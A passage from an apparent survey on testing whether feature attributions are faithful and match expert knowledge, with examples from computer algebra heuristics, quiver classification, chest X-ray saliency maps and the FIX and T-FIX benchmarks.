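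Yet Brown's heuristic works almost as well as gmods. On 1,019 benchmark problems, it found the fastest order 55.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for gmods and 16.7% for a random choice. Total computing time was 7,843 seconds with Brown's heuristic, 7,192 with gmods and 20,797 with random orders. The best possible total was 4,823 seconds. On a scale where random orders score 0 and the best possible time scores 1, Brown's heuristic scores 0.81 and gmods 0.85.

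Both results can be correct because a SHAP score measures how much a feature changes a classifier's output when 80 others are also available, while a heuristic may use that feature alone. The maximum power and the degree sum are closely related, and identical for a single polynomial. A classifier that already relies on the degree sum therefore gains little from the maximum power, which gets a low score even though it contains much of the same information.

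Which of two related features gets the credit may also depend on the training run. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and finds that averaging scores over at least 25 retrained models reduces reversals to below 1%. Features that are useful only for breaking ties affect few predictions, so their average scores are low even if they are decisive in those few.

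A higher score doesn't guarantee usefulness either. One of the 18 features records only whether a variable appears in the problem. Del Río and England (2024) found in *Lessons on Datasets and Paradigms in Machine Learning for Symbolic Computation* that it equals 1 for every variable in the benchmark problems, so it cannot help to choose an order there. The feature still ranked 14th in the SHAP vote, four places above Brown's second measure. The classifiers had learned from randomly generated problems, in which a variable may be missing.

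### How unbalanced data distorted the scores

These scores came from a second attempt. In the original training data, the fastest order was usually one of the two that eliminate x₃ first. Pickering and colleagues report that their first SHAP analysis mostly reflected a preference for these two orders and showed little about which features matter.

A classifier can do well on such data by favouring x₃ without comparing the polynomials carefully. Faithful scores will show that bias, but they can't test a theory in which variable names don't matter.

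Because the variable names are arbitrary, swapping x₁ and x₂ throughout a problem also swaps them in the fastest order, so researchers can create a correctly labelled example without running CAD again. Pickering and colleagues used this to balance their data, renaming the variables at random. The decision tree then chose much worse orders, which suggests that it had depended heavily on the imbalance. The other three classifiers performed about as well as before.

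Del Río and England (2024) measured the effect on five types of classifier, using a different set of problems, and tested all of them on balanced data. Training on balanced instead of unbalanced data reduced the total CAD time by 28% on average, and training on all six renamings of every problem reduced it by 38%. The nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy rose from 32.1% to 42.4% with balanced data and to 50.9% with all six renamings.

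The symmetry between variables also provides a check on the scores. If a classifier treats the variables alike, a feature of x₁ should score about as high as the same feature of x₂ or x₃. The neural network failed this check even after balancing, since its five highest-scoring features all describe x₂ or x₃. Adding the scores over the three variables hides this asymmetry.

The examples used to compute SHAP values also need balancing. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) reports that class imbalance can make SHAP explanations of clinical models unreliable. It recommends balancing both the cases to be explained and the background data, which supply values for absent features.

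### Testing the features as heuristics

If the high-scoring features matter for CAD, simple rules based on them should choose good orders. Pickering and colleagues made a heuristic from each of the top six features. Each heuristic eliminates the variable with the lowest value of its feature, breaks ties at random and repeats after the projection. They also combined features, using the second and third to break ties. Their best combination by total time, T1, uses the top three features in the order of the vote.

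| Heuristic | Rank in the SHAP vote | Fastest order found | Total time (seconds) | Problems completed (of 1,019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree sum (gmods) | 1 | 56.3% | 7,192 | 982.6 |
| Average degree | 2 | 54.4% | 7,139 | 983.5 |
| Sum of all powers | 3 | 54.9% | 7,525 | 975.3 |
| Average share of terms with the variable | 4 | 53.5% | 8,683 | 956.3 |
| Number of polynomials with the variable | 5 | 45.0% | 10,837 | 922.5 |
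| Sum of highest total degrees | 6 | 50.9% | 8,772 | 956.5 |
| T1 | 1, 2, 3 | 56.7% | 6,896 | 985.7 |
| Brown | 11, 18, 8 | 55.3% | 7,843 | 968.9 |

The numbers of completed problems are averages over 5,000 runs, because random tie-breaking makes the results vary. An order that exceeded the time limit counted as taking twice the limit.

The most interesting result is the average degree, which came from the SHAP scores alone yet is about as good a heuristic as the feature that del Río and England derived from theory. Among the six single features, those ranked higher in the vote also tend to give shorter times. The rank correlation is 0.89, and a random ranking would have a 1 in 60 chance of doing at least as well.

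The comparison lacks a control, however, because the researchers did not build heuristics from the twelve lower-ranked features. Brown's heuristic uses only lower-ranked features and was faster than three of the six heuristics, although its tie-breaking rules gave it an advantage. A fair test would include heuristics built from single features and triples chosen at random from the whole list.

T1 was 4% faster than gmods and completed about three more problems. But Pickering and colleagues tried all 120 ordered triples of the top six features on the same 1,019 problems, with no separate test set. The best of 120 results is usually partly due to luck. This concern is weaker for T1 than it would be for most other triples, because anyone following the vote would have tried T1 first. Another triple was only 0.4 seconds slower in total and found the fastest order more often, in 58.3% of problems.

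The gain also depends on how gmods breaks ties. T1 and gmods both start with the degree sum, so they differ only when it produces a tie. Gmods ended up choosing at random in 25% of problems, and T1 in 5%. In 2022, del Río and England broke ties by choosing the variable with the lowest number. On the same problems, that version of gmods took 6,945 seconds and completed 987 of them. T1 is less than 1% faster and completes about one problem fewer.

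The benchmark favours certain variable orders, so the lowest-number rule probably benefited from how people had named the variables. Random tie-breaking is therefore the fairer comparison. Even so, the lowest-number rule, though arbitrary, produced most of the improvement that T1 achieved with two additional features.

A different search, which did not use attribution scores, provides better evidence that the degree sum is useful. Florescu and England (2024), in *Constrained Neural Networks for Interpretable Heuristic Creation to Optimise Computer Algebra Systems*, tried 19,656 ordered triples of features, selected the one with the shortest computing time on random polynomials, and tested it on separate problems, mostly from applications. The selected triple also starts with the degree sum, and its other two features rank 6th and 5th in the SHAP vote. The resulting heuristic took 10,181 seconds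 on the test problems, compared with 10,580 for Brown's heuristic. This supports the theory about CAD, but it is not evidence that the four classifiers relied on the degree sum, because the degree sum would be just as useful in a heuristic if they had ignored it.

The advantage may not carry over to related algorithms. *Extensions of the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering Method for Quantifiers* (2024) presents a method that covers space with overlapping cells and can stop as soon as it finds a solution. Its evaluation compared an ordering based on the SHAP-derived features with a rule that favours variables that leave many constraints with only one unknown. The SHAP-derived ordering solved 9,821 problems and the other rule 10,232. It solved slightly more of the problems that have a solution (5,233 against 5,184) but far fewer of those that have none (4,588 against 5,048). The implementation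 fixed the whole order at the start, whereas T1 chooses each variable based on the latest projection, so that change may explain part of the difference.

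## Testing whether the model uses what the theory names

Researchers test whether a classifier relies on the feature a theory names by making an intervention, a deliberate change to the input or the model, and checking whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. They need this test because agreement between the scores and the theory doesn't show that the classifier uses the feature.

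Maple's Trager method provably fails on sin(x) + √x because of the sine, but it should be able to integrate x + √x. If the attribution scores of a Trager classifier single out sin, replacing sin(x) with x should raise the predicted probability of success. If the prediction stays low, the scores misdescribe the classifier, even if they match the theorem.

### Deleting a feature

The simplest intervention is to delete the highest-scoring features. It is evidence against the explanation if the output barely changes, or changes no more than when the researcher deletes the same number of features at random. This does not hold when a formula has several features that are each enough to cause failure. If a formula contains both a sine and a logarithm, deleting the sine should leave the Trager prediction low, so the test needs formulas with only one such symbol.

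A large change in output can also mislead, because the altered input may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Barket and colleagues write each operator before its arguments, so 1 + cos(x) becomes the sequence +, 1, cos, x. Deleting cos leaves +, 1, x, which is the formula 1 + x. Deleting + leaves 1, cos, x, which isn't a formula, so the classifier's output for it may mean nothing. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that it is hard to tell whether performance dropped because the deleted features mattered or because the new inputs were out of distribution. According to *GInX-Eval* (2023), the risk is even greater for graphs because they are discrete.

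Valid formulas can also differ from a model's training data. Barket and colleagues (2025) trained models to rank Maple's methods. Their best model chose the best method for nearly 90% of generated formulas but only 73% of those in Maple's test suite. Of the test suite formulas it got wrong, 57% contained symbolic coefficients, such as the a in ax², which the training data lacked.

### Swapping a feature and building matched pairs

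Replacing a feature with a similar one keeps the input closer to the training data than deleting it does. In a formula, for example, swapping one single-argument function for another preserves the length and structure of the sequence. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) similarly shuffles the features of selected vertices within the graph instead of deleting them, and averages the predictions over ten shuffles. But it treats the results only as a comparison of explanation methods under the same procedure.

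A swap that removes the named property without changing the prediction counts against the explanation. So do swaps between harmless symbols, such as sin for cos in a Trager formula, if they change the prediction as much as removing the property does.

Swaps can also inadvertently produce formulas with no elementary antiderivative, whereas the Maple data contain only formulas with known antiderivatives. For example, replacing x with sin(x) in x·e^(x²) gives such a formula. The classifier has probably seen few formulas like it, and many methods will fail on it for reasons unrelated to the swap.

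A matched pair avoids this problem if the researcher checks both formulas. They should differ only in whether they meet the precondition, and both should resemble the training data. For Trager, x + √x and sin(x) + √x are close to such a pair, since both have simple antiderivatives. The researcher can run Maple on each formula to find out what the classifier should predict. If the true results differ and the classifier gives both formulas the same prediction, it isn't using the precondition on that pair. A single pair can still mislead, because sin(x) + √x is also one symbol longer. Testing many pairs with different structures makes it less likely that some other difference explains the result.

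### Retraining without the feature

Hooker and colleagues proposed a method called remove-and-retrain to deal with unfamiliar inputs. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, researchers mask a fixed share of the highest-scoring features in every input, train a new model on the masked data and measure its accuracy. They compare this with the accuracy of a model trained after masking the same share at random. If the two are about equally accurate, choosing features by score was no better than choosing them at random. According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular explanation methods did no better than random.

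Retraining on masked inputs makes them familiar, but it produces a different model from the one the scores describe. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that retraining is more an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. Even if a new Risch classifier did just as well without abs, the original could still rely on it, because the new one might have found a substitute, such as the roots that may often accompany abs.

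The masking also has to hide which formulas contained abs. If every abs became the same placeholder, the placeholder would identify exactly the same formulas, and the new classifier would lose no information. Merging abs with a common symbol such as sin would work better.

### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers can also change the vectors inside the model instead of the input. For example, they could run a classifier on |x| + eˣ and replace the vector at the position of abs with the one from sin(x) + eˣ. At the embedding layer, this is the same as swapping the symbols. In a later layer, it tests whether the information is still at that position. If the prediction doesn't change, the position no longer matters from that layer on, although other positions may already have picked up the information. Copying a vector from a real formula is safer than setting it to zero, but the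 mixture can still be a state that no real input produces.

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) compares changes to the input with changes inside the model for graph neural networks. These networks give each vertex a list of numbers and update it repeatedly using messages from neighbouring vertices. Removing an edge can mean deleting it from the graph, or keeping it and setting its message to zero. If a vertex averages three messages, deleting two of the edges raises the weight of the third message from 1/3 to 1, while setting their messages to zero leaves it at 1/3.

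Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two kinds of removal are equivalent in networks that add up messages with fixed weights. Their experiments confirmed this to within 0.00001 for all nine combinations of dataset and network. They also tested 11 combinations with networks that adjust the weights according to the number of neighbours or the content of the messages. In 10 of these, the comparison between two edge rankings depended on the kind of removal. In nine, each ranking did better under the kind of removal used to construct it. An explanation method can therefore score well partly because the test uses the same definition of removal.

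### Quivers and Vatne's theorem

Chau and colleagues describe a success with quivers, which Jesse He and colleagues achieved in *Machines and Mathematical Mutations* (2024). It is one of the few cases in which researchers compared an explanation with a theorem and also intervened.

A quiver is a set of vertices joined by arrows. It can have several arrows between the same two vertices, but no arrow from a vertex to itself and no pair of arrows in opposite directions. Mutation at a vertex v changes the quiver in three steps:

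1. For every path a → v → b, add an arrow a → b.
2. Reverse every arrow that touches v.
3. Cancel any pairs of opposite arrows.

For example, mutating 1 → 2 → 3 at vertex 2 adds 1 → 3 and reverses the other two arrows, which produces the directed triangle 1 → 3 → 2 → 1. Mutating at 2 again restores the original path.

Deciding whether a sequence of mutations can turn one quiver into another is generally hard, but some families have a simple test. A quiver is of type A if mutations can turn it into a single path, and of type D if they can turn it into a path with a fork at one end. It is of type E if they can turn it into a quiver with three arms that meet at one vertex, with lengths 1, 2 and at least 2.

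Vatne proved that every type D quiver belongs to one of four subtypes, each with its own central structure:

- **Subtype I** has a fork, in which two vertices each have a single arrow, both joined to the same third vertex.
- **Subtype II** has two directed triangles that share an arrow.
- **Subtype III** has a directed square with nothing else attached to two of its opposite corners.
- **Subtype IV** has a directed cycle of at least three arrows, each of which may also be a side of a triangle outside the cycle.

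The rest of the quiver consists of type A pieces, which can attach only at certain vertices. Any quiver with one of these structures and correctly attached pieces is of type D, so the theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition.

### What the network learned about type D

He et al. trained a graph neural network on about 70,000 quivers with six labels (A, D, E and an affine version of each). The affine version of type D comes from a path with a fork at both ends. The network was 99.2% accurate on 160,120 test quivers. The labels did not include Vatne's subtypes.

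They scored the edges with PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced. PGExplainer trains a second, smaller network to choose the edges that matter. For an edge between vertices i and j, the smaller network takes the lists of numbers that the original network computed for i and j, and outputs a number ωᵢⱼ. During training, this becomes a random edge weight between 0 and 1:

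weight = sigmoid((ln ε − ln(1 − ε) + ωᵢⱼ)/τ),

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and a small τ pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. In the limit of small τ, the edge stays with probability sigmoid(ωᵢⱼ), so ωᵢⱼ = 2 means an 88% chance. The original network then classifies the weighted graph, and training adjusts the smaller network until this prediction is close to the one for the full graph. A penalty on size discourages it from keeping every edge.

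A high score therefore means that an edge helps preserve the prediction when other edges are missing, but deleting that edge may not change the prediction. If a graph had two structures that were each enough for the prediction, PGExplainer could keep one of them, and deleting it would have no effect. The scores also have no sign and don't add up to the output, unlike those of integrated gradients.

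For type D quivers, the high-scoring edges matched the structures in Vatne's theorem. He et al. also found that a linear classifier could distinguish the four subtypes with 99.7% accuracy using the activations in a hidden layer, although the network had never received the subtypes as labels.

The hidden layer contains the information, but the network may not use it to recognise type D. The structures have different shapes, so even a network with random weights might produce different values for them in that layer. The study reports no comparison with such a network. A further test could remove the directions in the hidden layer that distinguish the subtypes. If the type D predictions stayed the same, the network would not need that distinction in that layer to make them.

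### The deletion test

He and colleagues then deleted the high-scoring edges from 32,066 type D quivers and ran the network again. Buan and Torkildsen's counting formula gives the same number of type D quivers with 11 vertices, so the test probably covered all of them.

| Prediction after deletion | Quivers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 14,916 | 46.5% |
| Type E | 14,238 | 44.4% |
| Type D (no change) | 2,581 | 8.0% |
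| Another type | 331 | 1.0% |

The prediction changed for 92% of the quivers, which is good evidence that the deleted edges affect the network's output. The switches to type A also fit the theorem, since only type A pieces remain after the central structure is removed. The type E predictions are harder to interpret because they are almost as common as the type A predictions.

Some of them may be correct. For example, attaching a path of seven more vertices at a in the directed square a → b → c → d → a gives a type D quiver of subtype III. Deleting either arrow that touches a leaves a single path, which is type A. Deleting either of the other two arrows leaves three arms that meet at a, with lengths 1, 2 and 7, which is type E. A change to type E can therefore show that the network has classified the altered quiver correctly.

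Other type E predictions may result from unfamiliar inputs. All six types contain only connected quivers, because mutation never splits a quiver into separate parts. Deleting an arrow can split a quiver, and then none of the six labels is correct. The network must still output one of them, and it may tend to output E for such quivers.

Researchers could help distinguish between these explanations by working out the true type of each altered quiver that stays connected and comparing it with the prediction. The same check would clarify the 2,581 predictions that did not change. If a quiver is still of type D after the deletion, the unchanged prediction is correct, and PGExplainer has missed part of the structure. If it is no longer of type D, the network is either using something else or misclassifying an unfamiliar input.

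The study also lacks a control that deletes random edges. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) uses random edge masks as a control when comparing explanation methods. For the quivers, the control should delete as many edges as the original test and split the quiver equally often. If it also changed about 92% of the predictions, the original result would show only that the network is sensitive to missing edges. If most predictions stayed at D, the highlighted edges would clearly matter more to the prediction than random ones. The control would also show how often the network predicts E after random deletions.

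The choice between deleting edges and silencing their messages probably matters less here, because the quiver network appears to add up its messages with fixed weights. If it does, the proof by Di Mauro and colleagues implies that both methods give the same result.

A matched pair would avoid broken quivers. In a path of 11 vertices, attaching the last vertex one step earlier creates a fork and changes the quiver from type A to type D. Both quivers are connected and have ten arrows. If the network relies on the fork, its prediction should change from A to D.

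### Unexpected scores at the far end

PGExplainer also highlighted edges at the far end of some type D quivers, away from the central structure. Someone who knew only Vatne's theorem might have thought these scores were errors, since that end can be an ordinary type A piece.

The affine version of type D can have a type D structure at each end, so finding one doesn't settle whether a quiver is of type D or its affine version. The network also needs information from the other end. He and colleagues recognised that the far-end edges provided this information.

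Vatne's theorem implies that the far end matters, because a quiver with a second fork there violates the theorem's conditions on what can be attached. But a list of named features that included only the central structure would have left out the far end. When a classifier has several labels, the list should include whatever distinguishes each label from the others.

This reading of the scores is also easy to test. In a path with a fork at one end, moving the last vertex at the other end one step inwards creates a second fork. This changes the type from D to affine D but keeps the number of vertices and arrows the same. If the prediction doesn't change, the network is not using the far end the way the scores suggest.

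### A substitution test for the absolute value

A similar test could show whether Maple's Risch classifier relies on abs, as its strongly negative scores suggest. It would have five steps:

1. Select test formulas that contain abs exactly once, on which Maple's Risch method fails and the classifier predicts failure.
2. Replace abs with sin and leave everything else unchanged. For example, |x| + eˣ becomes sin(x) + eˣ.
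3. Run Maple on the new formula with the option `method=_RETURNVERBOSE`. This is the option that Barket and colleagues used to label their data, and it lists which methods succeed and which fail.
4. Discard the formula if no method can integrate it.
5. Run the classifier on the remaining formulas and record its output, both as a probability and before the conversion to one.

Sine is a suitable replacement because it takes one argument, like abs, but is elementary. Maple needs the formula's actual numbers, not the placeholders the classifier receives. If only the placeholders are available, the researcher must choose numbers and rerun Maple on the original formula as well as the modified one.

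The fourth step is necessary because some swaps make the problem much harder. The formula |x|·e^(x²) has the antiderivative e^(x²)/2 for positive x and −e^(x²)/2 for negative x, but replacing |x| with sin(x) gives sin(x)·e^(x²), which has no elementary antiderivative. If Risch fails on the new formula, that failure is not evidence about abs.

Deleting abs is a useful second version of the test. It turns |x|·e^(x²) into x·e^(x²), which is one symbol shorter but still valid. The two formulas are equal wherever x is positive, so the original's antiderivative still works there. If the swap and the deletion give similar results, neither the choice of sine nor the change in length is likely to explain them.

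Each formula then has one of four outcomes:

| | The classifier now predicts success | The classifier still predicts failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Risch now succeeds** | Abs affects both Maple and the classifier, as the experts' explanation implies. | Abs affects Maple, but the classifier's prediction depends mainly on something else. The negative score may be misleading. |
| **Risch still fails** | The classifier relies on abs, but Maple's failure has another cause. Abs is probably a shortcut. | Neither result depends on abs alone. The formula doesn't support the experts' explanation. |

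If the classifier still predicts failure after the swap, its logit (the output before conversion to a probability) shows whether the swap had a smaller effect. A large rise in the logit would support the negative score even if the logit stayed below the threshold for success.

Risch succeeds on most formulas in the data, but the test begins with ones on which it fails. Almost any change might therefore make success more likely, both in Maple and in the classifier's prediction, so many formulas could end up in the top-left cell even if replacing abs has no special effect. As a control, the researcher should change another function in the same formula, such as exp to sin, and leave abs in place. If the experts' explanation is right, the top-left outcome should be much more common when abs is replaced than in the control.

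Another control would replace abs with a function that causes the same theoretical problem, such as the sign function. Its square is 1 for every non-zero x, so in a field it would have to be 1 or −1 everywhere. If the classifier has learned something close to the theory, it should still predict failure. This test wouldn't work on the 2024 classifiers because their training data contained no special functions apart from abs, but the data Barket and colleagues used in 2025 do include such functions.

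The formulas with abs on which Risch succeeds need to be counted separately. If they are common and the classifier still predicts failure for them, it has learned a stricter rule than Maple's behaviour justifies.

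## When the reference is expert judgement and not a theorem

A mathematician can work out the true type of an altered quiver, and running Maple shows whether Risch succeeds on an altered formula. But in most fields, nobody can prove which parts of an input should matter, so researchers ask specialists. A specialist might give an opinion, mark regions of an image, or state a rule of thumb. Unlike a theorem, any of these can be wrong, and two specialists can disagree without either making an obvious mistake.

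### What an expert's marking records

Experts may also know the right answer for reasons the model does not share. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heat maps with outlines drawn by radiologists, who were given the correct diagnoses and asked to outline the disease. The outlines therefore record where the disease is, which may differ from what a person would need to see to recognise it. For example, doctors often judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, but an outline of the finding covers only the heart. If a network made the same comparison, its heat map might highlight the edges of the chest and so overlap less with the outline.

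In the study, two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others independently drew a second set to show how well humans agree. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, compared the two sets on the 1,294 findings that both groups had marked. Although both groups had the same instructions, the second group's outlines typically covered only 68% as much area as the first group's. Neither size is more correct, but the choice of reference affects the results. By one measure, the second group located seven of eight findings better than boxes of the same size in other positions. When Qiu used the second group's outlines as the reference and tested the first group against them, the number fell to four.

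A dataset with one annotator per image can't show differences between annotators. According to Qiu, the 984 boxes in ChestX-ray14, a widely used collection of X-rays, come from one radiologist per image, who saw the name of the finding before drawing the box.

### Collecting the judgement

Several experts should therefore mark the same inputs independently. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance in the same way as Han and Kim's formula for DNA motifs. Suppose two computer algebra specialists each mark 20% of the symbols in a set of formulas as likely to make the Risch algorithm fail. If they marked symbols at random, they would still agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of them, mostly by leaving the same symbols unmarked. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

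The experts should finish their judgements before they see any attribution scores, because a specialist can often find a reason for a pattern after seeing it. This may have happened with the absolute value symbol. *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value* describes a blinded design for the related question of how much each training image contributes to a model. Three radiologists relabelled 300 chest X-rays without seeing the original labels or the images' scores. The set mixed the 100 most valuable images, the 100 least valuable and 100 random ones.

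People's ratings of finished explanations are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 37 professionals assessed explanations that scored the parts of a programming prompt, and found them meaningful and useful. The researchers also ran a test that didn't need human opinion. They added text to prompts, kept only additions that left the model's output unchanged, and checked that the added text received very low scores.

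If experts do rate finished explanations, some of these should be decoys. A researcher can make a decoy by randomising some of the model's weights, as in the test by Adebayo and colleagues. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found that randomising only the final layer made heat maps almost unrelated to the originals, with a mean rank correlation of 0.03 for one network and −0.13 for another. If experts who don't know which maps are decoys rate the decoys as highly as the real maps, their approval is not evidence about what the model learned. The decoys should have a similar texture and spread to the real maps, or experts may recognise them by appearance.

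Agreement among experts also provides a realistic target for the scores. Researchers should calculate it by comparing each expert with the others, because comparing experts with a consensus that includes their own markings exaggerates agreement. Heat maps can sometimes exceed this target. In the Saporta study, they overlapped the reference outlines better than the second group of radiologists did for two of ten findings, although *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes the radiologists' agreement in that study as a performance ceiling. The size of the outlines may be part of the reason, because an outline with 68% of the reference's area cannot have an overlap above 0.68, even if it lies entirely inside the reference.

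### Saliency maps and radiologists

Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods and found that Grad-CAM performed best overall. Grad-CAM uses gradients to combine a network's last image features into a coarse heat map. They measured overlap as the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. They also recorded the hit rate, or how often the map's highest point fell inside the reference outline. On average, Grad-CAM's overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists'. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

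The maps for an accurate network could also match the outlines poorly. The network was very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but the hit rate for them was only 36%. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the network or the attribution method caused the poor matches.

The gap was still large in the results Chapagai and colleagues published in November 2026. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 of the Stanford findings, the Grad-CAM hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Grad-CAM itself may partly explain the transformer's lower figure, because its maps for the transformer agreed poorly with those from LIME and SHAP.

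These rates look closer together than they should because even a random point sometimes hits. In Qiu's comparison, the median reference outline covered 19% of the image. If random points hit about 20% of the time, the convolutional network achieved (57.5 − 20)/(88.8 − 20), or about 55%, of the radiologists' improvement over chance, and the transformer achieved about 26%.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a plausible map indicates a correct prediction. For each map, they divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. Attribution spread evenly over the image would give a value of 1. They then calculated how often a correct positive prediction had a higher value than a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

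For the convolutional network, the result was 48% at the training hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi, where the network's own confidence did better, at 69%. When the researchers combined confidence with the plausibility of the maps to detect errors, the combination was never meaningfully better than confidence measures alone. It was worse in Hanoi because the detector had learned a pattern from the training hospital, where errors went with slightly more plausible maps.

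A likely reason is that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which lies in the chest as real evidence does. The whole chest is a coarse reference, so a map could score well while pointing to the wrong part of a lung. A more precise expert reference might therefore reveal more errors. Still, the result shows that a map that points to a medically sensible place gives little reassurance about an individual prediction.

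### FIX: grouping features as experts do

*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attribution method divides an input into the same units that experts use, since methods often score pixels while surgeons, for example, talk about organs. Its six datasets come from cosmology, psychology and medicine. For photographs of gallbladder surgery, surgeons outlined the organs. For chest X-rays, a pretrained network outlined the 14 anatomical structures used as the reference, because the researchers found no dataset with both disease labels and anatomical outlines.

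The other four datasets use formulas, developed with experts, instead of outlines. For instance, in maps of matter in the universe, a group of pixels scores well if it contains only dense clusters or only empty voids.

Where outlines exist, the score takes three steps:

1. Each group proposed by the method gets its overlap with the best-matching expert group.
2. Each pixel gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if none does.
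3. The final score is the average over all pixels.

Suppose an image has four pixels, and experts group them as {1, 2} and {3, 4}. A method that proposes only {1, 2, 3} has an overlap of 2/3 with the first expert group. Three pixels get 2/3 and the fourth gets zero, so the final score is 0.5. A method that puts all four pixels in one group also scores 0.5, although it has not separated anything.

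This weakness affects the real results. On the surgery images, a single group containing the whole image scored 0.465, while the best grouping method, a general image segmentation model, scored 0.364. Under the formula, 0.465 is the average share of the image occupied by the largest expert-defined structure. On the cosmology maps, random groups scored 0.551, and all but one of the methods scored between 0.548 and 0.559. The methods were easier to tell apart on the chest X-rays, where a simple technique that joins similar neighbouring pixels scored 0.342, compared with 0.215 for the whole image and 0.043 for random groups.

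A high FIX score means that an attribution method could report its results in units an expert recognises. FIX does not measure whether the important groups receive high attribution scores, and some of the methods it tests divide up the image without using the classifier. The attribution scores would therefore still need the faithfulness tests described earlier.

### T-FIX: scoring written explanations

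Several of the same researchers later applied the idea to language models. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) scores the explanations that a model writes for its own predictions. It therefore evaluates text, not attribution scores, and does not test whether the written reasons caused the prediction.

An AI research tool drafted criteria for seven tasks from the literature, and ten experts then corrected them. One criterion for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that an age above 65 increases the risk. The experts left about 90% of the criteria unchanged. This may mean that the draft was good, but people who review a finished list may also miss things they would have included in their own.

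Another language model then scores each explanation in four stages:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects claims that the input does not support or that do not explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and scores each group as a complete (1), partial (0.5) or failed (0) match.
4. It gives each claim the score of its best group, or zero if it has none, and averages over all the claims.

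For example, an explanation of a sepsis prediction might make four claims. The claim that the patient is 70 gets 1 because it fully matches a criterion. The claim that the patient has a fever gets 0.5 because the relevant criterion requires several abnormal signs. The claim that the patient looks distressed gets 0 because the records don't mention it. A remark about the time of arrival also gets 0 because it is irrelevant. The explanation's score is the average, 1.5/4 = 0.375.

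To validate the pipeline, six of the researchers checked 35 explanations containing 295 claims, with two people checking each explanation. They gave half credit for partly correct results. Average accuracy was 94% for splitting the text, 87% for filtering and grouping, and 92% for the final scores. However, agreement between checkers (κ) was 0.72 for splitting the text and only about 0.40 for the other two steps, so they often disagreed about the steps that require the most judgement. The experts also reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task and largely agreed with the scores. In one disagreement, the pipeline gave full credit to a claim that fading at all wavelengths supports a particular type of supernova, but the experts wanted partial credit because many short-lived objects fade in this way.

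Havaldar and colleagues tested six models, each with four styles of prompt. The models were available in January 2026, and newer ones have since surpassed them. The table gives the range over all 24 combinations of model and prompt style.

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological parameters from maps of matter | 0.626 | 0.907 |
| Type of astronomical object from its changing brightness | 0.537 | 0.891 |
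| Politeness of a message | 0.641 | 0.898 |
| Emotion in a comment | 0.655 | 0.916 |
| Safe and unsafe areas in gallbladder surgery | 0.506 | 0.772 |
| Cardiac arrest from heart recordings | 0.221 | 0.675 |
| Sepsis risk from health records | 0.300 | 0.562 |

The scores depend on which model judges the explanations. One set of explanations for the cosmology maps scored 0.901 with the usual judge, 0.749 with another and 0.653 with a third. The rankings were more stable, so comparisons under the same judge are more reliable than the absolute scores.

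Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent correlation between the scores and accuracy across the seven tasks. On the cardiac arrest task, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 0.675, but only 45% of its predictions were right. With the same style of prompt, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.529 and was right 68% of the time.

### Evidence that experts do not use

A model may use good evidence that experts don't, so a higher alignment score need not mean a better explanation. *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks* reports a test in which five cardiologists used a published procedure to identify the manufacturers of pacemakers and similar devices from X-rays. Their accuracy ranged from 62% to 89%, and a neural network did significantly better than the best of them. The researchers suggested using its saliency maps to show people how to tell the devices apart. Grading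 the maps by their resemblance to the cardiologists' procedure might have penalised the network for using better evidence. Similar grading might also have penalised an explanation that highlighted the average degree, which nobody had considered relevant to variable ordering before the SHAP study.

Alignment can also improve while faithfulness gets worse. Qiu multiplied a classifier's heat map by a second map showing how unusual each part of an X-ray was. The second map came from a network trained without disease labels. The combined map reached a minimum overlap with radiologists' boxes for 60% of findings, averaged over disease types, compared with 53% for Grad-CAM. Part of the gain came from drawing smaller boxes. But when Qiu covered parts of the images and measured how the classifier's output changed, the combined map was the least faithful of the three maps tested, which is understandable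 because the second map contains no information about the classifier.

One defence of these benchmarks is that an explanation also has to be usable by the person who receives it. Jin and colleagues want features "designed by experts, for experts", because a surgeon can discuss an organ but not thousands of separate pixels. Havaldar and colleagues present expert alignment as a supplement to faithfulness. They argue that clinicians and scientists need reasoning they can check against accepted principles, and that a correct answer with irrelevant reasons may depend on a spurious feature. They also made the criteria replaceable, so that experts who disagree can each use their own.

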